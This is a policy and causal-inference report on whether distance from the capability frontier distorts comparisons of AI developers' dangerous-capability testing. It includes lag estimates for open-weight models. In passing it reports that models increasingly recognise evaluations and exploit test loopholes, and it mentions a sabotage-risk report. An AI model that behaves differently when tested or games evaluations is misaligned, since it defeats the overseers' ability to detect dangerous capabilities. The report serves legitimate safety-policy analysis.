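# Distance from the capability frontier as a confound in comparing AI developers' catastrophic-risk testing

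## Why developers are compared, and why their distance from the frontier matters

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, were publishing long reports on whether their newest models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published even a policy on such risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies.

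At least two differences between these groups could explain the contrast. The companies that publish the reports have closer links with the people who work on catastrophic AI risk, and they also build stronger models. Their best models are at or near the capability frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given date (normally counting only publicly released ones). That makes them leading developers, while trailing developers are those whose best models are clearly behind. Close links and strong models tend to occur together, which makes it harder to attribute the testing to the links.

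### What the tests look for

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. It measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities, which may be far more than an ordinary user sees. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes automated research on the grounds that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

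In biology, for example, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with what it calls uplift trials, which measure how much extra help a person gets from the model. In a typical trial, people without specialist training work on a weapons-related task, some with the model and some with only ordinary sources such as the internet, and the testers compare how far each group gets. According to METR, Anthropic also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The trials matter more here than the question sets, because a model can know a lot of biology and still add little to what a novice could find with a search engine.

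For cyberattacks, the fullest recent example is in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company tested its Astra model. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included some of the answers, it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on that test, Astra found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

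### From a test result to a safeguard

A score means little until someone has decided what counts as too dangerous. That is the job of a risk threshold, a capability level at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. Developers set their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which catastrophic risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The three leaders use different systems:

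- Anthropic pairs each threshold with a set of protections. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon, for instance, calls for "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.
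- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant ones. A model that reaches neither counts as an acceptable risk.

Astra went through the whole sequence. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 the company warned that Astra might reach this level and slowed its release (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached it. By then it had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests (91.5% in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor)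 and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It also decided to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

A test can have this effect without proving that a model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

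Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, and Fried noted that OpenAI admitted its limits would block some legitimate security work. So a developer has a commercial reason not to examine its models too closely, however capable they are.

Each developer also sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can change what happens when they do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind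 and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges.

### Why people suspect that ties matter

Safety-community ties are a developer's links, through founders, staff, funders or evaluators, with the people and groups who work on catastrophic AI risk. These ties vary in degree, and signs of them are easy to find in the leading developers' policies. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own to September of that year. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach draws on METR's proposal. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, someone at the company posted a detailed personal explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety.

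None of this shows that the ties caused the testing. A company might cite METR because it wanted a ready-made template for something it was going to do anyway.

Whether ties cause testing matters to people deciding how to reduce catastrophic risk. They can take jobs at AI companies, fund outside evaluators, or push for laws that require every developer to test. If ties cause testing, the jobs and the funding look like good uses of effort. If developers start testing once their models become dangerous enough, regardless of who works there, ties explain less of the testing and some of that effort might do more good elsewhere.

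No one can observe how Anthropic or OpenAI would have tested without ties to the safety community, so the obvious substitute is to look at developers whose ties are weak. If DeepSeek tests little and Anthropic tests a lot, the difference is supposed to be the effect of the ties. This inference holds only if the weakly tied developers are similar to the strongly tied ones in everything else that affects testing and are not influenced by them. Both conditions are doubtful when one group is behind the other in capability.

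### What distance does to the comparison

Trailing developers may have less to test for. If a model cannot exploit flaws that are already public, its developer learns little by paying experts to test it against a hardened browser. Under a framework like Google DeepMind's, a model clearly below every threshold needs no special safeguards.

Even if ties had no effect on testing, leading developers would still test more, because their models are closer to the thresholds. These developers also have closer ties, so an observer would see ties and testing rise together and could easily credit the ties for the extra testing. Distance from the frontier can therefore make ties look more influential than they are. This would make it a confound, a factor that influences both things being compared and so creates or distorts an apparent effect of one on the other.

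Trailing developers can also copy what the leaders have learned, because the leaders' frameworks and some of the working knowledge behind them are public. For example, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes which cyber thresholds its member companies are converging on and how to test for them. A developer with no links to the safety community can learn all this for free. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including the Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati company G42 and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

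If some of those companies took up practices that began with METR and Anthropic, they now do more than they would have done in a world without a safety community. That is a spillover, an effect of one developer's practice on another, and it spoils the picture of life without ties. The gap between the two groups comes out too small, and ties look less influential than they are. (Copying could also widen the gap, if a trailing developer reads a leader's reassuring results on a model of similar strength and skips its own tests. How often that happens is hard to know from outside.)

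There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Which is bigger depends on how far behind the trailing developers are and how much they borrow.

### Testing, publishing and testing well

Comparisons of developers tend to conflate whether a developer tested its model, whether it published the results, and whether the tests were any good. Outsiders mostly see what a developer publishes and infer the rest.

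Developers decide whether to publish results separately from whether to test. OpenAI made a separate pledge in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep releasing its findings with each frontier model. It did so for Astra, which it released with a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind writes reports on individual models, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Even companies that publish a lot withhold some information. Anthropic, for example, removes sensitive details from its risk reports before release.

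At the other end, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment. The institute works from public material and a company survey, so an F could mean that a developer ran no serious tests or that it ran some without disclosing them. Alibaba has staff who might have run such tests, since the institute credits both its model team and its security team with safety work. Silence is still some evidence of not testing, because a company with reassuring results has good reason to publish them, though one with alarming results has less.

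Sometimes an organization other than the developer tests a model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes cyber tests that the British government's AI Security Institute ran on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The model's safeguards mostly did not interfere with the tests. The results provide some information about the model but don't show whether DeepSeek had checked the same thing before release.

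The quality of testing also matters. Developers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's capabilities, and a test can miss a capability that the testers do not elicit. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Like Anthropic, xAI, the developer of Grok, would pass a simple count of who publishes, since it has published a framework and some tests. But the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on AI research capabilities and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

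Good testing is also getting harder, and is hardest at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and rested on more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A trailing developer whose model was far below that threshold could reach a firmer answer with much less work, and its report would be much shorter.

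## How distance can distort a comparison: the causal reasoning

The usual way to correct for distance is to adjust for it by comparing strongly tied and weakly tied developers that are about equally far from the frontier. This often improves the estimate of the effect of ties, but it makes the estimate worse under some plausible accounts of how companies come to have ties and strong models.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses causal diagrams to work out which factors an analyst should adjust for. In these diagrams, an arrow means that one thing can affect another. A diagram for AI developers needs to include at least safety-community ties, distance from the frontier, testing, and resources (mainly money and skilled staff).

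In the causal diagram, the arrow from a developer's ties to the safety community to its testing represents the effect people want to measure. Distance from the frontier also affects testing, because a developer with a weak model may have little to test for. Resources plausibly affect all three, since they help a developer train a strong model, pay for tests, and hire people who already belong to the safety community. The arrow between ties and distance is the hardest to draw, because ties may help a developer reach the frontier, being at the frontier may help it form ties, or money and talent may explain both.

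If resources bring both ties and a strong model, and the strong model leads to testing, then ties and testing are linked through resources. Cinelli and colleagues call this a back-door path. To estimate the whole effect of ties on testing, an analyst has to block every back-door path, leave alone the paths that run forward from ties to testing, and avoid opening new misleading paths. Distance from the frontier can sit on a back-door path or a forward one, and an analyst can't tell which from figures on who tests.

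### When distance is a confound

Suppose a rich developer hires many of the best researchers. Some of them happen to worry about catastrophic risk, so the developer acquires ties. The researchers also train a strong model, which gives the developer something to test. In this case adjusting for distance helps, because it blocks the back-door path.

Cinelli and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, the raw association equals the true effect plus the product of the strengths of the arrows along the back-door path. With invented strengths of 0.6 from resources to ties, 0.7 from resources to closeness to the frontier, and 0.5 from closeness to testing, the back-door path adds 0.21. If the true effect of ties is 0.2, the raw association is 0.41, about twice the true effect, and adjusting for distance brings it back to 0.2. The same adjustment works if closeness to the frontier itself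 leads to ties, for example because outside evaluators prefer to work on the strongest models.

Adjusting for distance is not enough if rich developers also test more simply because they can afford to. Resources then affect testing directly, so the analyst has to adjust for them as well. Adjusting for a crude measure of distance, such as "near" versus "far", also removes only part of the distortion if the developers with strong ties in the "near" group are also the nearest to the frontier.

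### When distance is a mediator

Now suppose the ties came first. Researchers who care about catastrophic risk join a developer because its founders share their concern, and the developer starts testing once their work has brought its models to the frontier. Distance is then a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect. Comparing only equally distant developers removes the part of the effect that passes through distance, a problem Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. If ties affected testing only through distance, the adjusted estimate would be zero even though ties caused the testing.

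Whether this is a mistake depends on what someone wants to know. A donor thinking of funding a new safety-minded developer should care about the total effect, including the tests the developer will run because its models have become dangerous. (Those tests may not count as a benefit, since the developer also created the danger.) A researcher thinking of joining an existing company will hardly change its place in the race, so he or she wants to know the direct effect, which is how much more a developer with ties tests than one without them at the same distance. Adjusting for distance is the right way to estimate the direct effect, unless something unmeasured influences both distance and testing.

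Cinelli and colleagues illustrate that exception with a puzzle from medicine. Babies of smokers are more likely to die than babies of non-smokers, yet among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's small baby must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, and those other reasons can be deadlier than smoking. Likewise, a weakly tied developer at the frontier got there by some other means, perhaps a rich parent company, whose money and lawyers may also lead to testing. Adjusting for distance would then compare strongly tied developers with unusually diligent weakly tied ones, making ties look less influential than they are.

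Distance may well be both a confound and a mediator. If so, neither the raw figure nor the adjusted one gives the total effect, and the best hope is to adjust for whatever led to both ties and strong models, such as each developer's money and staff before it formed its ties. No such earlier measurement is possible for a company whose founders brought the ties with them, because it had those ties from the start.

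### When distance decides who enters the comparison

Many comparisons cover only "frontier" companies. This works like adjusting for distance, because the remaining developers are all roughly the same distance from the frontier. If distance is a confound, the restriction removes much of the distortion, though the result holds only for developers near the frontier. If distance is a mediator, the restriction removes part of the effect of ties, and readers can't see the loss because the comparison leaves out the developers far behind.

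A different selection effect arises when testing itself makes a company more likely to be included in the comparison. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with a bell that rings whenever either of two coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other shows heads. Suppose a survey covers only companies with published safety frameworks, and a company publishes one either because of its ties or because it already tests. The weakly tied companies in the survey will then mostly be ones that test. The survey leaves out weakly tied companies that don't test, so ties seem to matter less than they do.

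The distortion can be large enough to see in real data. In a British study of mothers and children, Munafò and colleagues found practically no link between a genetic score for smoking and the mothers' education (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no link). In a sub-study of about 1,000 pairs with complete DNA samples, which smokers were less likely to be in and educated mothers were more likely to be in, the odds ratio was 1.20. In simulations the bias was small when the two traits only weakly influenced who took part, but ties and testing probably strongly influence who publishes a safety framework.

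Cinelli and colleagues note one exception. If only the outcome affects who enters the sample, the restricted sample can still show whether there is an effect, though not how big it is. Surveys of safety frameworks probably don't meet this condition, because ties can lead a company to publish a framework before it tests much.

### Twelve invented developers

A hypothetical group of 12 developers, six near the frontier and six far behind, shows how adjustment works and how fragile it can be.

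| | Strong ties | Weak ties |
|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | 4 of 4 test | 1 of 2 test |
| Far behind | 0 of 1 test | 1 of 5 test |
| All developers | 4 of 5 test (80%) | 2 of 7 test (29%) |

The raw gap is 51 points. But four of the five strongly tied developers are near the frontier, compared with two of the seven weakly tied ones. Standardisation corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of near and far developers. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, describes it as a weighted average, in which the rate in each layer counts in proportion to that layer's share of the whole population. Here each layer holds half of the developers:

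- With strong ties, half of 100% plus half of 0% makes 50%.
- With weak ties, half of 50% plus half of 20% makes 35%.

The adjusted gap is 15 points. If distance is purely a confound, it accounts for about 36 of the 51 points in the raw gap, or 70%.

If the only strongly tied developer that is far behind did run tests, the standardised rate for strong ties would rise to 100%, the rate for weak ties would stay at 35%, and the adjusted gap would grow to 65 points. The raw gap would rise only to 71 points, so distance would explain less than a tenth of it. One company's decision would make distance a minor explanation instead of the main one, because in the adjusted figures that company represents all six developers that are far behind.

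Other entries matter almost as much. If the one near-frontier developer in the original table that doesn't test is changed to one that does, the adjusted gap falls to minus 10 points, as if ties discouraged testing. When a diagram can't settle the matter, Cinelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the answer changes under different assumptions. With 12 developers, an analyst can change each doubtful entry in turn and report the range of results.

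The worked example in *Causal Inference* has 20 heart patients. In the raw figures, those who got a transplant were 1.26 times as likely to die as those who didn't, because patients in critical condition got transplants more often. Standardising for condition brings the ratio to exactly 1, meaning the transplants had no effect. Hernán and Robins admit that 20 people are too few for definite conclusions, so they ask the reader to imagine that each one stands for a billion identical people, an assumption nobody can make about AI companies.

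Standardising also requires each level of distance to contain some developers with strong ties and some with weak ones, a condition statisticians call positivity. Without the lone far-behind developer with strong ties, the table would have an empty cell and the analyst couldn't standardise. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal methods for anthropologists, distinguishes cells that are empty by chance from cells that are empty by necessity. If safety researchers and evaluators only work with companies near the frontier, the cell for far-behind developers with strong ties may stay empty even as more data comes in.

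A statistical model could still fill in the missing group by extrapolating from the others, but the answer would rest on the model's assumptions. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, data can't support valid causal conclusions where positivity fails, even if there is no confounding. It is safer to compare developers only at distances where both kinds exist. In the example, that leaves six near-frontier companies and a gap of 50 points. It gives no information about the companies far behind, whose lack of testing prompted the comparison.

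### Distance from the frontier and distance to a threshold

Distance from the frontier can lead a developer to test less without being a good reason to do so. For example, journalists, customers and evaluators may scrutinize weaker models less, so the developers of those models feel less pressure to test. That would be enough to confound a comparison. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how many better models exist, so only its distance from a risk threshold justifies less testing.

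Developers' own thresholds mostly depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability thresholds by how much a model would help someone cause severe harm. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep lighter safeguards on a model that was "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds, regardless of how the model ranked against OpenAI's.

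Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* similarly distinguishes frontier targets, which concern the best models at any time, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Once someone has reached a fixed capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so weaker developers reach it while the frontier moves on. A developer that stays nine months behind the leader can therefore be well below a threshold one year and above it the next.

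The first of two complications is marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI uses this idea to make its risk assessment depend partly on other developers' behaviour. By that logic, a trailing model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already on the market. But the leader's model may have safeguards that the trailing one lacks, which weakens the argument. Someone the leader's model refuses to help can turn to the trailing model, especially if it is open-weight and users can remove its safeguards.

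The other complication concerns automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for this danger based on whether a model breaks the recent trend in AI progress. A model well behind the frontier could hardly do that, so here the two kinds of distance nearly coincide.

### When the excuse expires

Suppose a leading developer's model reaches a threshold at time T, and the capability lag is L months, meaning that the trailing developer's model is as capable as the leader's was L months earlier. The trailing model then reaches the threshold at T + L. Until about then, the trailing developer can argue that there is little to find. If the leader crossed the threshold in January and the lag is nine months, the trailing developer can make that argument until about October.

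This assumes that the lag stays constant and that a lag measured on general benchmarks also holds for the dangerous capability. If the trailing developer is catching up, it will cross sooner. For example, if a nine-month lag shrinks by half a month every month, the crossing moves from October to July.

In practice nobody knows L exactly. If it is equally likely to be five, nine or 13 months, the average is still nine, but by June there is a one-in-three chance that the trailing model is over the threshold. A developer that waits until October will have run that risk for four months, and would be wiser to plan around the shortest plausible lag.

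Release dates are an imperfect guide to the lag because companies hold models back for different lengths of time before announcing them. Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, makes this point in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* If the leader had its model for months before the announcement, the true lag is longer than it looks. But a trailing developer may also have an unannounced model that is already as capable as the leader's, in which case trailing is no longer an excuse, though outsiders don't know it. The trailing developer is best placed to find out whether it has caught up, by testing its model.

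A developer that needs M months to test its model and add safeguards has to start by T + L − M. In the example, if the shortest plausible lag is five months and the work takes three, the developer has to start by March, two months after the leader crossed. If the work takes longer than the shortest plausible lag, the starting date falls before T, so a developer that waits for a leader's announcement will start too late.

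Google DeepMind tries to allow for this with "alert thresholds", lower levels meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gave the company only 10% for how often it tests, because the company doesn't say how large its safety buffer is or what determines its testing schedule. For open-weight models in particular, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises leaving a wide margin, for example by setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert.

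Imperfect tests are another reason for a margin. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) assume that tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − exp(−kx), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and x is how far the model has gone past the threshold. The chance of detection is therefore zero at the moment of crossing.

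In an invented example where x is measured in months of progress and k is 0.2, a developer whose model is three months past the threshold has a 45% chance of detecting the crossing. Doubling the sensitivity raises the chance to 70%. A developer that has invested little in its tests will therefore tend to notice late, unless it also tests for milder capabilities that appear before the dangerous one.

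### When a test is worth its cost

The expiry rule gives a date, but a developer can also reason directly from the odds. A simple decision rule is to run a test if

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the model is over the threshold, H is the harm that testing would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the test, including any delay to the release. The test breaks even when p equals C divided by H. Because H can be enormous for catastrophic risks, a small p can be enough.

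Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from an attack route by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success, then compare the results with and without AI. If there are 200 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed and each success does $50 million of damage, the annual harm is $200 million. If a model over the threshold raises this to 300 attempts with a 3% success rate, the harm rises to $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. If thorough testing catches 80% of such models and the safeguards that follow prevent half of the added harm, H is $100 million.

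A thorough test by outside experts might cost $5 million, which is worth paying only if p is above 5%. A trailing developer that puts p at 1% can reasonably skip it. But suppose an automated screening test costs $50,000 and flags 90% of models that are over the threshold and 10% of those that aren't. If the model passes, the chance that it is over the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the developer can stop there. If the model is flagged, the chance rises to about 8%, which justifies the expert test. Only about 11% of models would need the expert test, so on average the two-stage procedure costs $590,000 and avoids $900,000 of harm.

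METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, also starts with preliminary, low-cost tests. A developer far behind may have a good reason to skip uplift trials but not to skip all testing. A comparison that counts both omissions as "tests less" obscures this difference.

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface and can be higher for an open-weight model. But if users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a test prevents harm mainly by leading the developer not to publish the weights. For a developer that would publish them whatever the result, H is close to zero, so under the rule it should not test. This is a poor defence for not testing, since the test is useless only because the developer has decided to ignore the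 result.

The developer pays for the test, but most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore test too little at any distance from the threshold, and outsiders can't distinguish its silence from that of a company with a low p.

### Why spillovers survive adjustment

Even with hundreds of developers and perfect data on distance and resources, the comparison would still depend on the assumption, which is probably false, that one developer's ties don't affect another developer's testing. In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) write each unit's outcome as a function of its own treatment and every other unit's, and only its own treatment matters if there are no spillovers. If there are spillovers between developers, a developer's testing can change when others gain or lose ties, even if its own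 ties stay the same.

In an experiment in Kenya, researchers gave about $400 to half of the households in some villages and nothing to anyone in others. Three years later the recipients were consuming $235 a month and their neighbours $188, a difference of $47. But households in the villages without transfers were consuming $217, only $18 less than the recipients. The neighbours were a poor comparison group because the programme had apparently made them worse off.

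With AI developers the spillover probably runs the other way, because weakly tied developers can copy the leaders' tests. In the 12-developer example, suppose the two weakly tied developers that test do so only because they borrowed methods from strongly tied ones, so neither would test without a safety community. The adjusted rate for weak ties would then be 0% instead of 35%, and the gap would be 50 points instead of 15. Adjusting for distance can't recover those 35 points, because developers copy both near the frontier and far behind it.

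The researchers in Kenya could detect the spillover because they had villages where nobody received money. There is only one AI industry, so there is no unaffected one to compare it with. The years before safety frameworks existed are a poor substitute, because models were also much further from the thresholds then.

At best, the adjusted comparison estimates what would happen if one more developer had ties and everything else stayed the same. That is useful to someone deciding where to work, but a funder deciding whether to support the safety community as a whole needs to know the community's effect on all developers together, which could be much larger.

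The route of influence also matters. Ogburn and VanderWeele's *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) distinguishes contagion, in which one person's outcome affects another's, from direct interference, in which one person's treatment affects another by a different route. If a trailing developer tests because it saw a leader testing, that is contagion. A law that made the leaders test could have the same influence. If the trailing developer tests because safety researchers at a leading developer published their methods, the influence comes from the ties themselves, and a law that only required testing might not replace that influence.

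## How far behind trailing developers are: measurements of the capability lag

How long a trailing developer can cite its distance from the frontier as an excuse for less testing depends on L, its capability lag in months. Estimates of L for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Most of the spread comes from differences in which tests are used and how scores are converted into months.

### From test scores to months

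No single benchmark can rank all AI models, because old benchmarks become too easy, new ones replace them, and no tester runs every model on every benchmark. Analysts instead use item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to estimate one ability score per model from whatever results exist. An exam board can similarly compare students who sat different papers if some of the questions overlap.

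CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures.

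The published scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10. In May 2026 CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each ±28 points. The 460-point difference is 2.65 in the formula's units (460 ÷ 400 × ln 10). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, θ − δ is therefore 2.65 for GPT-5.5, which would solve it about 93% of the time (σ(2.65) ≈ 0.93). DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

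To convert a trailing model's score into a lag in months, an analyst lists the leading models by release date and finds the first one that scored at least as high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

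Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, scored slightly higher at 153.5, which implies a lag of five months. GPT-5 scored slightly below Kimi but a little closer to it than Gemini 3 Pro did, so measuring from the most similar model gives a lag of more than eight months. CAISI also fits a straight trend line to each country's record-setting models, which makes the estimated lag depend less on any one model's release date.

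The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests, because Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results and refits all the models together, so some of the errors cancel out. Even so, an error of a point or two can easily change the estimated lag by several months.

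### Estimates from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024 a common estimate was that open-weight models were about a year behind. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V3 was almost 10 months behind when it came out in December 2024, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

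In October 2025, Epoch AI published a much lower estimate, an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or about 7 ECI points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied widely over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model in 2024, and the gap narrowed again in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

Two estimates from May 2026 seem to contradict each other. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January, or 8 ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11).

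Part of the disagreement comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resampled datasets. This rule favors the open model, and does so more when the scores are noisier. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

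The gap in points also looks larger than four months of progress. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Some of this discrepancy remains under the stricter rule because the leading models' scores rise in jumps. If a trailing model scores between two leading models, its lag is measured from the later one, even though it hasn't matched all of that model's improvement.

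The lag can also be measured without an ability scale, by counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross a score threshold on a benchmark. Thresholds can be set, for example, at every 5% of the maximum score. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, this method put open models four to six months behind closed ones in spring 2026 on benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

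By summer, Z.ai had released a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in its own cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

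Later estimates are at the upper end of that range. In September, Epoch AI's running list of results, *Open-weight models*, reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of the ECI to measure GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and the best open-weight model on that scale.

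It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The threshold method shows it growing since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks. yaroslavvb shows it shrinking from almost ten months to between two and three and a half months, and AISI also found a narrower gap in cyber. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect at the end of November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, an immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

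Changes in the measuring scales make a trend harder to see. Epoch AI described its 7-point gap in October 2025 as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026 it had refitted the index, and the same two models were less than 3 points apart, so the October and May gaps are not in the same units. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all past models with a single set is a mistake. On a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026, those of 2023 score so low that their order is mostly noise.

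### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with benchmark results suggesting it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests and found V4 Pro most similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
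| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

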